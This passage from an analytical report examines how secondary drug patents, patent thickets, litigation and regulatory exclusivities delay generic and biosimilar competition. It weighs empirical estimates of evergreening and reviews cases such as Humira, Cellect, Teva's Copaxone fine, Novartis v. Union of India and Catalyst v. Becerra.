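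In *FTC v Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a patent holder may break antitrust law by paying a challenger to stay off the market. AbbVie had paid nobody, but the plans argued that it had let the biosimilar companies sell in Europe more than four years earlier than in the United States in exchange for the American delay. The Seventh Circuit replied that each settlement was lawful and that combining them did not make them unlawful. Three companies had accepted 2023 entry dates in the United States although they apparently had no plans to sell in Europe. AbbVie's European patents were also narrower, and by October 2018 it claimed protection for only three of the nine conditions that Humira treats.

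Wilson Sonsini's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Claims Brought Against AbbVie* notes that the Seventh Circuit was the first appeals court to apply *Actavis* to biosimilar settlements. A column published by Competition Policy International (2022) criticises the decision for leaving antitrust law no role as long as a company stays within the scope of its patents. *Actavis* required courts to consider antitrust policy as well.

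The court had the better argument on Europe, mainly because of those three companies. Its treatment of the thicket is less convincing. An entrant might hope to defeat 20 families of patents but could hardly defeat 132 unrelated ones, so how the patents are related matters to anyone deciding whether to fight. The court also left it to AbbVie and its challengers to dispute the patents' validity, but they had already settled. The patent office had reviewed only a few of the patents. Its appeal board found three invalid, AbbVie withdrew two that were under review, and AbbVie kept others that the office upheld or declined to review. Nobody asked the office to review most of the rest. Those patents may have been valid, but they helped keep competitors out for six years without a court ever ruling on their validity.

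### Limits on patents that outlast their siblings

The rule against double patenting became more important once patents began to receive extra time for delays at the patent office, because two patents with the same description and filing date could then expire on different days.

Cellect, a company that sued Samsung over camera technology, had several related patents that would all have expired at the same time without these adjustments, according to Justia's *In re Cellect, LLC* (2023). In August 2023 the Federal Circuit held that courts must use the adjusted expiry date when they check for double patenting. Cellect's longer-lasting patents were obvious variants of one that had expired earlier, so they were invalid. Sterne Kessler's *In re Cellect, LLC* notes that terminal disclaimers would have saved them, but Cellect could no longer file any because the patents had already expired.

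This reasoning does not apply to patent term restoration. According to a passage quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *In re Cellect, LLC*, the court looks at the expiry date before restoration because a different statute governs restoration. Crouch (2023), in *Double Patenting and Patent Term Adjustment*, adds that a terminal disclaimer cuts off an adjustment for patent office delay, whereas restored time is added after the disclaimed date.

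Drug companies feared that *Cellect* would invalidate their best patents. The patent on Viberzi's active ingredient was the first filed and granted in its family, and a 467-day term adjustment moved its expiry from 14 March 2025 to 24 June 2026. Later continuations had no such adjustment and so expired earlier, and a trial court used them to invalidate the original patent. The Federal Circuit reversed the decision in *Allergan v MSN* in August 2024. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Obviousness-Type Double Patenting Rule* explains that a later-filed, later-granted patent that expires earlier cannot invalidate the first patent filed and granted in the family.

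The two decisions are reasonably consistent. The first patent on an invention keeps the term added to make up for patent office delays, but such adjustments cannot extend patents on obvious variants beyond the first patent's expiration. Neither decision limits how many of these variant patents a company may own, and *Cellect* gives companies a reason to file more terminal disclaimers.

### Device listings and Europe's divisional patents

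In *Teva v Amneal*, decided in December 2024, the Federal Circuit restricted which patents can trigger the thirty-month stay. Amneal wanted to sell a copy of the ProAir HFA inhaler, and Teva sued over patents it had listed in the Orange Book. Amneal asked the court to order five of them removed because they claimed parts of the inhaler but not the albuterol inside. Teva replied that the FDA had approved the whole inhaler, so a patent on any part of it belonged on the list. The court held that a listed patent must claim at least the active ingredient, and ordered Teva to remove the five.

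The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had challenged more than 100 Orange Book listings in November 2023, and the ruling supports those challenges. A company may still sue over its device patents, but it now has to persuade a judge to stop the copy from going on sale. The decision does little for makers of biosimilars, who never faced the automatic stay. They struggle instead to find the relevant patents. The FDA's list for biologics, the Purple Book, contains fewer than 4 per cent of the patents that Frakes and Wasserman identified.

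The European counterpart of a continuation is a divisional application, which an applicant splits off from an earlier application and which keeps its filing date. On 31 October 2024 the European Commission fined Teva €462.6 million for misusing divisional patents on its drug Copaxone and spreading misleading information about a competing product. The Commission found that Teva had filed the divisionals in stages, on the drug's manufacturing process and dosing schedule. It also found that when rivals challenged a patent and seemed likely to win, Teva withdrew it before the European Patent Office could issue a ruling that would threaten the others. The rivals then had to start again against the next patent. Teva denied wrongdoing and said it would appeal.

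This is close to the serial litigation that American generic makers complain about, yet the Commission treated it as an abuse of a dominant position. The case differs from Humira partly because Teva repeatedly avoided a decision on patents it was still using to deter rivals. The difference also reflects a broader European rule, already visible in the AstraZeneca case, that a dominant company can break competition law through steps that patent law permits.

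### Proposals to thin out the patents

In May 2024, the US patent office proposed a rule to counter *Ortho v Smith*. A company filing a terminal disclaimer would have had to promise not to enforce the new patent if anyone defeated a single claim of the earlier patent as obvious or not new. If nine variants depended on one original patent, an entrant could then have overcome all ten patents by defeating the original. With a 70 per cent chance of defeating each patent, the entrant's chance of overcoming all ten would have risen from about 3 per cent to 70 per cent, or somewhat less if the original was stronger than the variants.

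Patent owners fairly objected that courts normally judge each claim separately, and that a broad claim can be invalid while a narrower one deserves protection. The proposed rule would also have applied to every industry. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if courts invalidated 10 per cent of biologic patents, the rule would have made another 8.5 per cent unenforceable. The FTC supported the rule, but the patent office withdrew it in December 2024 after receiving more than 300 comments, citing a lack of resources.

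Two bills in Congress would limit how many patents a drug maker can sue over, without limiting how many it can obtain. The Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in 2024 and its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, generally caps at twenty the number of later patents that a biologic's maker may assert against a biosimilar company. Patents filed up to four years after the drug's approval mostly escape the cap. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the cap would exclude 4.8 per cent of the average biologic's patents. An entrant with an independent 70 per cent chance of defeating each of twenty patents would still have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating them all, so the bill would save it legal fees without improving its odds very much. The other bill, introduced in 2024, would let a company assert only one patent from each group linked by terminal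 disclaimers, which would exclude about 31 per cent of biologic patents. Neither bill appears to have become law by October 2026.

Hemphill and Sampat would prefer a closer examination of each patent when a company lists it in the Orange Book. Companies added only 645 patents to the list between its 2022 and 2023 editions, so the work would be manageable. It would remove bad patents and make good ones harder to attack in court, because they would have passed a second examination.

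Since January 2025 the patent office has charged an extra $2,700 for a continuation filed more than six years after the earliest application in the family, and $4,000 after nine years. These fees are trivial for a company that can earn tens of millions of dollars from a month's delay. But in October 2025 the office proposed making patents harder to challenge by restricting reviews before its own appeal board, where a challenge is cheaper than in court. The proposal would generally bar a review if another tribunal had already upheld the patent or was likely to rule first. It would also require a challenger who obtained a review to give up arguing elsewhere that the patent was obvious or not new.

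## How much time do secondary patents add?

A secondary patent stops delaying generics when it expires, a court invalidates it, or a generic maker finds a way around it. Its expiry date therefore shows only the longest possible delay, and generics often arrive sooner.

### Three answers for one drug

Suppose a company files the primary patent on a drug in year 0 and starts selling the drug in year 12. The primary patent expires in year 20 and a secondary patent on the formulation expires in year 26. A generic maker challenges the secondary patent, wins, and starts selling its copy in year 21.

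Going by the listed expiry dates alone, the secondary patent adds 26 − 20 = 6 years. An investor would also allow for the chance that the challenge succeeds. If the generic maker has a 70 per cent chance of winning and entering in year 21, and must otherwise wait until year 26, the expected date of entry is 0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 26 = 22.5, so the patent adds 2.5 years on average. In the end, the generic entered one year after the primary patent expired. The secondary patent caused that delay only if the generic would otherwise have been ready in year 20.

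These answers can differ widely, as they do for the HIV drug Kaletra, a combination of lopinavir and ritonavir. In 2012 Tahir Amin and Aaron Kesselheim identified 108 patents on Kaletra and ritonavir. They calculated that these could delay generics until at least 2028, twelve years after the patents on the basic compounds expired, according to the systematic review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?* The first generic arrived in December 2016. *One product, many patents* (Gupta, 2023) says the primary patent expired in May 2014, which makes the delay about two and a half years. Amin and Kesselheim's figures imply that the basic patents expired in 2016, which would make the delay less than a year.

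### Years added on paper

Kapczynski, Park and Sampat (2012), in *Polymorphs and Prodrugs and Salts (Oh My!)*, read the claims of 1,304 Orange Book patents on drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1988 and 2005. They separated patents that claim the ingredient from those that don't, because a formulation claim in an ingredient patent adds no time. They calculated how long each type of secondary patent lasted after the drug's other protection ended.

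| Type of secondary patent | Drugs with an ingredient patent | Drugs without one | All drugs with this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | 4.7 years | 9.3 years | 6.5 years |
| Salt, crystal or other chemical variant | 4.7 years | 8.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Method of use | 4.9 years | 10.5 years | 7.4 years |

The rows overlap because one drug may have all three types, so they can't be added together. For drugs with no ingredient patent, the count starts when regulatory exclusivity ends, usually five years after approval. These drugs had no primary patent to extend, and the secondary patent was their main protection. The first column, which shows between four and five years, is therefore the better measure of evergreening on paper.

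Companies sought late patents more often for their best-selling drugs. Among the top quarter of drugs by sales, 26 per cent had a formulation patent filed after approval, compared with 11 per cent in the bottom quarter. Kapczynski and colleagues see this as a sign that companies deliberately try to lengthen their monopolies on lucrative drugs. The pattern is consistent with that, but a company also has more reason to improve a drug that millions of people take. The researchers left litigation out of their figures but argued that even a patent that a court eventually invalidates can give its owner years of exclusivity.

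Feldman (2018), in *May your drug price be evergreen*, counted additions to the Orange Book rather than years of added protection. She examined every drug on the American market between 2005 and 2015 and found that 78 per cent of the drugs associated with new patents were existing drugs. Most companies that added protection did so more than once. She concluded that drug companies were largely recycling old medicines instead of creating new ones.

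Some of that 78 per cent reflects the time it takes to grant a patent. In the sample that Kapczynski and colleagues studied, the patent office granted about 46 per cent of secondary patents after the drug's approval, but companies applied for only about a fifth after approval. A patent that a company applied for during development can appear years later as an addition to an existing drug. The share is also high because existing drugs far outnumber new ones in any given year. Feldman's study shows that additions are common, especially for blockbusters, but it does not measure how long they delay generics.

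Frakes and Wasserman built a database of 515 biologics and found that the average patent on a biologic expires 12.8 years after the first patent on the same drug expires, compared with 4.5 years for chemical drugs. This gap doesn't measure how much time secondary patents add to a biologic's monopoly, because the first patent to expire may be a minor one and may expire before any biosimilar could have won approval. The figure is also an average over patents, including pending applications, so it can be shorter than the gap between the first and last expiry. If three patents on a drug expire in years 20, 30 and 40, the average gap is ten years, but the last patent expires twenty years after the first.

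Frakes and Wasserman also found that the twenty biologics with an FDA-approved biosimilar had an average effective term of 18.6 years, ranging from 13 years for the eye drug Eylea to 29 for the anaemia drug Epogen. Patents cannot explain all of this, because the United States had no short approval route for biosimilars until 2010, more than twenty years after Epogen's approval. They regard 18.6 years as a likely lower bound, since most biologics still have no biosimilar. That is a reasonable guess for older biologics, but one approved in the past twelve years could not have a biosimilar yet, regardless of its patents.

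### How challenges shorten protection

In *Evergreening, patent challenges, and effective market life in pharmaceuticals*, Hemphill and Sampat (2012) studied the effect of patent challenges by generic makers, using drugs that first faced generic competition between 2001 and 2010. According to Written Description's 2011 blog post *hemphill sampat on pharma market life*, a draft of the article covered 125 drugs, with an average of 12.2 years between a drug's approval and the approval of its first generic.

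Drugs with higher sales had patents that lasted longer, but their effective terms were no longer than those of other drugs. Generic makers had challenged patents on 78 of the 125 drugs, but challenged a patent on the active ingredient for only 27 of them. They concentrated on weaker patents that expired late. Challenged drugs had longer nominal patent protection than unchallenged ones, but generics entered the market after about the same time. Hemphill and Sampat concluded that challenges were offsetting much of the evergreening. Sampat discloses in *Patents, Patients, and Profits* that a programme of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, funded their research on challenges.

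Their later work extends the comparison to generics approved between 2000 and 2023. On average, the last patent on the brand-name drug expired 17.5 years after the drug's approval, but the first generic was approved after 13.0 years. Hemphill and Sampat call a patent "non-binding" if it had not yet expired when the first generic was approved. By this definition, 65 per cent of the secondary patents were non-binding, compared with 24 per cent of the primary patents.

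A non-binding patent may still have caused a delay. The formulation patent in the example above would count as non-binding because it was due to last until year 26, yet it may have kept the generic off the market from year 20 to year 21. Hemphill and Sampat's earlier article, *When do generics challenge drug patents?*, found that additional patents, even weak ones, generally improve a company's ability to keep generics out.

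The effective term has mostly stayed between 12 and 14 years since 2000, while companies have obtained many more patents. The median number of Orange Book patents per drug rose from one for drugs approved in 1985–87 to seven for those approved in 2012–14. Over a similar period, the share of drugs facing a challenge rose from about 21 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for those approved between 2005 and 2010. The effective term could have stayed stable because the extra patents were harmless, or because generic makers spent a great deal of money defeating them. The rise in challenges, and the drugs they target, suggest the second explanation is closer to the truth.

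Hemphill and Sampat cite an estimate that between 2000 and 2008, early generic entry after patent challenges saved buyers of blood-pressure drugs $42 billion and cost the drugs' makers $32.5 billion.

Secondary patents do not reliably compensate companies for long clinical trials, which use up time on the primary patent, though companies sometimes defend them on that ground. Hemphill and Sampat found that drugs with long trials and drugs with short ones had about the same number of years between approval and the last patent's expiry. But generics arrived sooner after approval for drugs with longer trials, because challengers defeated many of the later patents.

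These averages have two limitations. Hemphill and Sampat measured when the FDA approved a generic, not when it went on sale, and a settlement can delay sales for months or years after approval. Also, only 341 of their 826 drugs had a first generic approval between 2000 and 2023. Some of the others were too new to have one, but some may have kept their monopolies for longer than these averages.

### What one more patent does

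Comparing drugs with many patents to drugs with few cannot show how much delay a patent causes. Companies patent their most valuable drugs most heavily, and generic makers are most eager to copy those drugs. If each patent delays generic entry but valuable drugs also attract earlier challenges, the two effects can cancel out, and patents will appear to add no delay.

Gupta avoided this problem by using differences between patent examiners. Some grant a larger share of applications than others, so similar applications can have different outcomes depending on who reads them. In her data, a secondary patent application was 5.7 percentage points more likely to succeed when the examiner's usual grant rate was ten points higher. She assumed that an examiner's leniency affects when generics arrive only by making a grant more likely, and compared how long each drug kept its monopoly after the primary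 patent expired.

Gupta's sample for this test covered 267 drugs approved between 1985 and 2010. She estimated that an additional secondary patent delayed the first generic by 10.6 months. The average drug had 3.4 such patents, so she put the total delay at 36 months, or 22 per cent of the drugs' average monopoly of 13.4 years. Her July draft (Gupta 2021) had estimated 18.3 months per patent and 2.7 patents per drug, for a total of just over four years. The estimated effect of one patent fell by more than 40 per cent between the two versions.

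The 10.6-month estimate applies to borderline applications that a strict examiner would have refused. Patents that any examiner would grant may cause longer delays. The multiplication is also valid only if the fourth patent adds as much time as the first, but two patents that expire on the same day may delay a generic little longer than one would.

Gupta's own averages suggest that three years is too high. In her wider sample of 431 drugs, primary protection ended on average 10.9 years after launch, and the first generic arrived after 13.1 years. Secondary patents can't account for more than that 2.2-year gap, and other causes of delay, such as a small market, may explain part of it. The three-year estimate could still be right if the drugs in her smaller sample had a longer gap.

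The timing of generic entry is still good evidence that these patents matter. About 20 per cent of the drugs got their first generic when primary protection ended, and another 8 per cent got it exactly when a later patent or exclusivity expired. That 8 per cent would be hard to explain if generic makers could ignore the later rights.

UCLA Anderson Review's *$52.6 Billion* reports her estimate that the extra time cost American buyers $148.3 million per drug, or $52.6 billion for 355 drugs. The estimate excludes biologics and any delay from process patents, which the Orange Book does not list. It would be lower if the average delay were closer to two years than three.

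She also found that drugs with more novel molecules got longer extensions, which weakens the claim that companies gain time mainly by protecting trivial drugs. But she estimates that the extensions cost consumers between $3.6 billion and $12.2 billion for each additional new drug they encouraged, far more than a new drug costs to develop. Research centres at Wharton and UCLA, her former and current universities, funded the work.

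Repeated lawsuits over continuation patents can cause delays that do not show up in expiry dates. Sean Tu and colleagues described cases of this in December 2025, including Myrbetriq. These cases show that the tactic exists, but not how many months it adds to the typical drug's monopoly.

### The case against the evergreening claim

Some of the most alarming figures come from I-MAK, a campaign group that Amin co-founded. In 2018 it claimed that 68 patents covered Pfizer's nerve-pain drug Lyrica and would protect it from competition until 2038. In *USPTO Confirms Unreliable Patent Numbers by I-MAK in Drug Pricing Debate*, a paper for the Hudson Institute think tank, Mossoff points out that the Orange Book listed three patents on the drug, the last of which expires in 2027. The patent on the active ingredient expired in 2018. The FDA approved nine generic versions in 2019, and generics went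 on sale that year.

Mossoff found similar discrepancies for two drugs that prevent blood clots. I-MAK counted 31 patents on Eliquis and 32 on Xarelto, while he found three and six. When Senator Thom Tillis asked I-MAK to explain its method, Amin replied that the Orange Book was not a valid source and, by Mossoff's account, did not disclose how I-MAK had counted. Tillis suspected that the group had counted pending and abandoned applications along with granted patents.

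The Orange Book is incomplete, as Amin said, so Mossoff overstates its coverage when he writes that it identifies every relevant patent. But the missing process patents are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 68 to three. Frakes and Wasserman checked I-MAK's data on four top-selling chemical drugs and found 59 patents from the Orange Book and only 16 process patents. The Orange Book patents were also nearly eight times more likely than the others to appear in a lawsuit.

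At Tillis's request, the US patent office published its own study of 25 drugs in 2024. Mossoff reports that the office found three patents on Lyrica, three on Eliquis and five on Xarelto. The drugs in the study had between about three and sixteen years without generic competition, and several got generics before all their listed patents and exclusivities had expired. The office said it had not assessed I-MAK's data, so it did not formally test the group's method, but its counts contradict I-MAK's.

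Mossoff also argues that evergreening is a myth because drugs have far fewer than twenty years on the market before generics arrive, citing studies that put the average between 10 and 13.75 years. This argument fails because a patent's twenty years run from filing rather than from the drug's first sale. The drug in the example above had only nine years without competition, but its monopoly still lasted a year longer than its primary patent. Hemphill and Sampat, whose study Mossoff cites, attribute the stable average to generic makers defeating later patents, so their study cannot show that there were no such patents to defeat.

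Morris and Kresh (2024), in *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited*, present stronger evidence. They checked when generics arrived for more than a hundred of the top-selling drugs of 2012, and found an average effective term of 13.35 years. Patents and exclusivities that companies added after a drug reached the market did little to lengthen that term, and the number of patents had no significant correlation with its length. The study comes from the same George Mason University centre that published the survey criticising the word "evergreening".

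The lack of correlation is good evidence against using patent counts to predict when generics will arrive. It is weaker evidence that patents cause no delay, because companies obtain more patents on drugs that generic makers are more eager to copy, which could hide a delay. Gupta designed her test to address this problem, but it relies on assumptions about patent examiners.

Erika Lietzan argues in the Cato Institute's *The Evergreening Myth* that when a company patents a new version of a drug, anyone may still copy the old version once its patents expire. She is right about the law, but a cheap copy of the old version mainly helps patients who have not yet switched to the new one.

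The timing of new formulations gives some indication of why companies introduce them. *Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs* covers 206 drugs that the FDA approved as tablets or capsules between 1995 and 2010. A third of them had a new formulation by the end of 2021, and blockbusters were four times more likely to have one. Approvals of new formulations fell sharply after the first generic arrived, which the researchers took as support for the concern about evergreening. The same pattern could arise if the new formulations were useful, because a company earns much less from improving a drug that already has cheap copies. But most of the researchers' measures of a drug's medical value did not predict whether it would get a new formulation, which supports their interpretation.

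### Where the estimates agree and conflict

Studies that measure the effective term of chemical drugs agree closely, including those from opposite sides of the debate. All figures below are in years from the drug's approval or launch.

| Study | Drugs | Primary protection ends | First generic | Last protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 431 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 17.6 |
| Hemphill and Sampat | 341 | — | 13.0 | 17.5 |
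| Morris and Kresh | more than 100 | — | 13.35 | — |

In Gupta's data, later patents and exclusivities would add an average of 6.7 years if all of them held, but generics arrived an average of 2.2 years after primary protection ended. Critics who quote the last expiry date therefore put the typical delay at about three times its actual length. Defenders who quote thirteen years until generic entry have not shown that the delay is zero, because they don't compare that entry date with the date on which generics would have arrived without the later patents. Berkeley Policy Institute's *Evergreening's Empirical Chasm* makes this mistake when it treats generic entry after 12 to 14 years as evidence against evergreening.

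Generic versions of Lyrica arrived in 2019, contrary to I-MAK's prediction. Gupta disagrees with Morris and Kresh about whether later patents matter, but less than it first appears, because Morris and Kresh looked separately at rights added after a drug was on sale, whereas most of the secondary patents in the wider literature date from before approval. The most defensible estimate for a typical chemical drug seems to be about two extra years. A few bestsellers gained much more, and nobody has yet made a comparable causal estimate for biologics.

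### India's ban on minor variants

A country could also refuse to grant most secondary patents. Kapczynski and colleagues estimated the effect for a country where drugs had the same patents as in the United States. About 36 per cent of new medicines would have no patent, because nobody had patented their active ingredient, and the others could lose four or five years of protection. These are years of nominal patent term, so the effect on when generics arrive would probably be smaller.

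India came close to such a rule in 2005, when it began granting patents on medicines themselves to comply with World Trade Organization rules. Section 3(d) of its Patents Act bars patents on new uses of a known substance, and on new forms of one unless they are more effective. *The new patent regime*, a comment in an Indian medical journal, describes drug companies' lobbying to have the rule relaxed. The companies objected that they have to patent a molecule early, while its clinical advantages may emerge only in trials years later. The objection has some force, since a company may need a patent to fund the trial that would prove the benefit.

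The Supreme Court of India settled what "more effective" means in *Novartis v. Union of India* (2013). Novartis wanted a patent on a crystal form of imatinib mesylate, the active ingredient of its leukaemia drug Glivec. The court held that a medicine's efficacy is its therapeutic effect, so being easier to store or process does not make a form more effective. Novartis also had evidence that the body absorbed about 30 per cent more of the drug, but the court wanted proof that this improved treatment. It refused the patent but left open the possibility of patents on other new forms.

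Section 3(d) has had less effect on grants than the fame of this case suggests. Bhaven Sampat and Kenneth Shadlen found that Indian examiners rarely used it in its first years. When they did, they usually raised other objections too, such as obviousness, so many of those applications might have failed anyway. Their 2018 study of examiners' first reports found that objections under section 3(d) had since increased sharply, still mostly alongside other grounds. Examiners had also begun to raise it against primary patents, which the rule was not meant to stop. An objection in a first report isn't a final refusal, so these figures don't show how many patents the rule prevented.

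Ordinary patent rules may also remove many secondary applications in Europe. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Primary and Secondary Pharmaceutical Patents in Chile*, the European Commission found that pending secondary applications outnumbered pending primary ones thirteen to one, but granted secondary patents outnumbered granted primary ones only five to one. Refusals and withdrawals could explain the difference, but so could a recent increase in secondary applications, since pending applications are newer than granted patents.

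A ban like India's is more useful where few companies can afford to challenge a granted patent. Kapczynski and colleagues point out that countries without strong rewards for challengers, such as the American 180-day exclusivity period, cannot rely on generic makers to get weak patents invalidated in court. In those countries, a wrongly granted patent is more likely to last its full term.

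## What do regulatory exclusivities add to patents?

Generic makers can defeat a late patent in court, but they cannot challenge a regulatory exclusivity on the same grounds. The FDA must hold back their copies for a set time because the original company won approval for a qualifying kind of drug, even if that drug is a decades-old chemical. A rival can sue the agency for misapplying the law, but an old journal article that could invalidate a patent won't end the exclusivity.

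### Protected data and barred approvals

The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law*, a briefing for members of Congress, divides these exclusivities into two categories. One, data exclusivity, temporarily prevents rivals from relying on the original company's clinical trials, which generic applications depend on. A rival could run its own full trials and apply at once, but few companies would spend so much to sell an identical drug.

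Marketing exclusivity limits the FDA's power to approve competing applications. Exclusivity for rare-disease drugs is the strictest, because it blocks approval of the same drug for the same use even if a rival has paid for its own trials. The FDA can make an exception if the holder consents or cannot supply enough of the drug, or if the rival's version is clinically superior.

An exclusivity delays copies for longer if the FDA cannot review them until it ends. For a new chemical entity, the agency generally cannot accept a generic application for five years. If review then takes a year, the generic arrives after six years. The agency can review a copy during a rare-disease exclusivity, so the generic can be ready on the day the exclusivity ends.

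### The American periods

| Exclusivity | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entity | 5 years from approval | No generic application, or none for 4 years if it challenges a patent |
| New clinical study | 3 years from approval of the change | No approval of a copy that includes the change |
| Rare disease | 7 years from approval of the use | No approval of the same drug for that use |
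| Biologic | 12 years from first approval | No biosimilar approval, and no application for 4 years |
| Certain antibiotics | 5 extra years | Lengthens the new-chemical, new-study or rare-disease period |
| Paediatric study | 6 extra months | Lengthens existing exclusivities and, for chemical drugs, delays copies after patents expire |

The exclusivity periods for new chemicals, new studies, rare diseases and biologics run alongside any patents. The antibiotic and paediatric extensions begin only when another period ends. A new antibiotic for a serious infection can therefore have 10 years of exclusivity, five as a new chemical and five more as an antibiotic, or 10.5 years if its maker also studies it in children.

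Under the paediatric reward, a patent expires on its usual date, but the FDA waits another six months before approving a generic. If a court has invalidated the patent, the reward adds no delay for that patent, though it can still lengthen a regulatory exclusivity.

### Two drugs approved in year 12

The drug from the earlier sections won approval in year 12, and its primary patent, with restored time, expires in year 23.5. Its new-chemical exclusivity ends in year 17. If the company wins approval for a rare disease in year 15, that exclusivity ends in year 22. If it wins approval for a slow-release tablet, supported by a new trial, in year 18, that exclusivity ends in year 21. All three exclusivities end while the primary patent is still in force. If nobody can defeat that patent, the only regulatory exclusivity that delays a copy is the six months for a paediatric study, which moves the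 earliest generic entry from year 23.5 to year 24.

Suppose another company develops a drug from a compound that chemists described decades ago, so nobody can patent the ingredient. The FDA approves the drug for a rare disease in year 12, and the company's formulation patent lasts until year 28. A generic maker challenges that patent in year 16 and wins in year 18, but it still has to wait until the rare-disease exclusivity ends in year 19, or year 19.5 if the company has completed a paediatric study. If the disease had been common, the generic could have entered in year 18. If the drug had been a biologic, the FDA could not have approved a biosimilar until year 24.

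Most chemical drugs are closer to the first example. Hemphill and Sampat found that the first generic arrived on average thirteen years after approval, long after a five-year exclusivity would have ended. But Kapczynski and colleagues found no patent on the active ingredient for about 36 per cent of new medicines, so cases like the second example are not rare.

### New studies and further rare diseases

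A company can obtain another three years of exclusivity by changing an approved drug, for example by making a slow-release version. Akin's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the application must rely on a new study in people that was essential to approval and that the applicant conducted or sponsored. A study that only measures how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream does not qualify. Draft FDA guidance from March 2026 describes when one group of patients within a larger trial can be enough, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What’s New Pussycat*.

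*FDA Guidance Sheds (Some) New Light on 3-Year New Clinical Investigation Exclusivity* (Koblitz, Karst and Wicks, 2026) describes the three-year exclusivity as encouragement to develop follow-on products. It protects only the change to the drug, so the company's gain depends on moving patients to the new version before copies of the old one arrive, as with a secondary patent on a new formulation. Three years is much shorter than a patent term, but the company does not have to defend the change as inventive in court.

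A company can gain more time through successive approvals for rare diseases. If regulators approve one drug for three rare diseases in years 12, 15 and 18, the exclusivities end in years 19, 22 and 25. A generic maker can usually enter in year 19 by leaving the two uses that are still protected off its label, if no patent blocks it. Doctors may still prescribe the generic for those uses, so the later exclusivities are worth less than their dates suggest.

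Kaiser Health News (2017), in *Drugmakers Manipulate Orphan Drug Rules To Create Prized Monopolies*, counted about 450 drugs with rare-disease approvals since 1983. More than 70 of them were already on sale for common conditions, and more than 80 others had approvals for several rare diseases. These counts show that repeat approvals are common, but they don't measure how long the approvals delayed competition. Humira, for example, had rare-disease approvals, but its patents kept biosimilars out for longer than most of its exclusivities could have.

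Crestor, a cholesterol drug and a case study in FDA slides, shows how a holder may try to make a narrow exclusivity cover a whole market. Its new-chemical exclusivity ended in 2008. Its main patent expired in January 2016, but a paediatric study delayed most generics until July. In May 2016, the FDA approved Crestor for children with a rare inherited form of very high cholesterol, which gave its maker, AstraZeneca, seven years of exclusivity for that use.

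AstraZeneca argued that the FDA should not approve generics for anyone, because a generic could not safely leave the children's information off its label. The FDA rejected this argument, a federal judge refused to block the approvals, and several generics went on sale that July. A ruling for AstraZeneca would have delayed generics for millions of adults because of an approval for a very small group of children.

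### What six months earn

A company earns the paediatric reward by doing studies that the FDA has requested in writing. The studies don't have to show that the drug works in children, which is sensible because doctors also need to know when a drug fails. The FDA must accept the studies at least nine months before the relevant patent or exclusivity expires.

Within that deadline, a company has good reason to delay the study, although doctors meanwhile treat children without the results. The six months are added to the end of the drug's protection whenever the company does the study, and by waiting it can learn whether the drug sells well enough to justify the cost. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, postponing a $36.4 million study by eight years also reduces its present cost to about $21 million.

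The $36.4 million figure comes from *Labeling Changes and Costs for Clinical Trials Performed Under the US Food and Drug Administration Pediatric Exclusivity Extension* (Sinha and colleagues, 2018). It is the median cost of a drug's trials among drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. For the 48 drugs with enough financial data, the median return after trial costs was $176 million. An earlier study of nine drugs, *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li and colleagues, 2007), found net returns ranging from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million.

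The reward is so uneven because it depends on a drug's total sales, which are usually mostly to adults, not on how badly children need the study. Under Hemphill and Sampat's assumptions about generic prices, a six-month delay would cost buyers $160 million for a drug with annual sales of $1 billion. Paying for the trials directly would often cost less and could also fund trials of drugs with small sales. But a company can refuse a request for a study, and a payment that covered only its costs would give it little reason to agree.

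### *Catalyst v. Becerra*

The value of rare-disease exclusivity also depends on how much of the disease it covers. In November 2018, Catalyst Pharmaceuticals won approval for Firdapse to treat adults with Lambert-Eaton myasthenic syndrome, in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. Catalyst set a list price of about $375,000 a year. In May 2019, Jacobus, a small company that had been giving patients the same active ingredient for free, won approval for its own version, Ruzurgi, to treat children. Doctors could also prescribe Ruzurgi to adults, so Catalyst sued the FDA.

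The statute barred approval of the same drug for the "same disease or condition". According to Mayer Brown (2025), the FDA had long limited the exclusivity to the approved use, and it formalized this interpretation in a 2013 rule. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that interpretation in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act and Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc., v. Becerra* explains that the court held the wording plainly protected Firdapse against the same drug for anyone with the disease. Catalyst bought the rights to Ruzurgi in 2022.

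In January 2023, the FDA announced that it would obey the ruling for the drugs in that case but continue to apply its own interpretation to other drugs, according to JD Supra's *Oliver Twisted Again*. The agency lost again in *Neurelis v. Brenner* (2025). Cooley's *Better Late Than Never* (2026) reports that a court found too little evidence that Congress had accepted the FDA's interpretation by leaving the law unchanged.

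Congress then limited the exclusivity to the "same approved use or indication" within the disease, as part of a large spending act that became law on 3 February 2026. Koblitz (2026), in *FDA's Getting its Fix*, writes that the FDA had sought the change since 2021. Wilson Sonsini notes that the same act renewed a separate reward for developing drugs for rare childhood diseases. The reward is a voucher, which the company may sell, for faster FDA review of another drug.

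The court's interpretation fitted the old wording better, but the new rule is better policy. Under the court's interpretation, a company that had tested a drug only in adults could keep out a rival that had tested it in children. The new rule limits how much each exclusivity covers, but not how many exclusivities a company can earn. If a company wins approval for adults in year 12 and for children in year 17, its exclusivity lasts until year 19 for adults and year 24 for children.

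### Europe's reform

The European Union's current rule is known as 8+2+1. For the first eight years after a drug's authorisation, a generic maker cannot rely on the original company's data. For the next two years, regulators can approve the generic, but its maker cannot sell it. The company gets an eleventh year if it develops a new use with a significant clinical benefit during the first eight. Rare-disease drugs get ten years of market exclusivity, and approval for another rare disease can start a new ten-year period.

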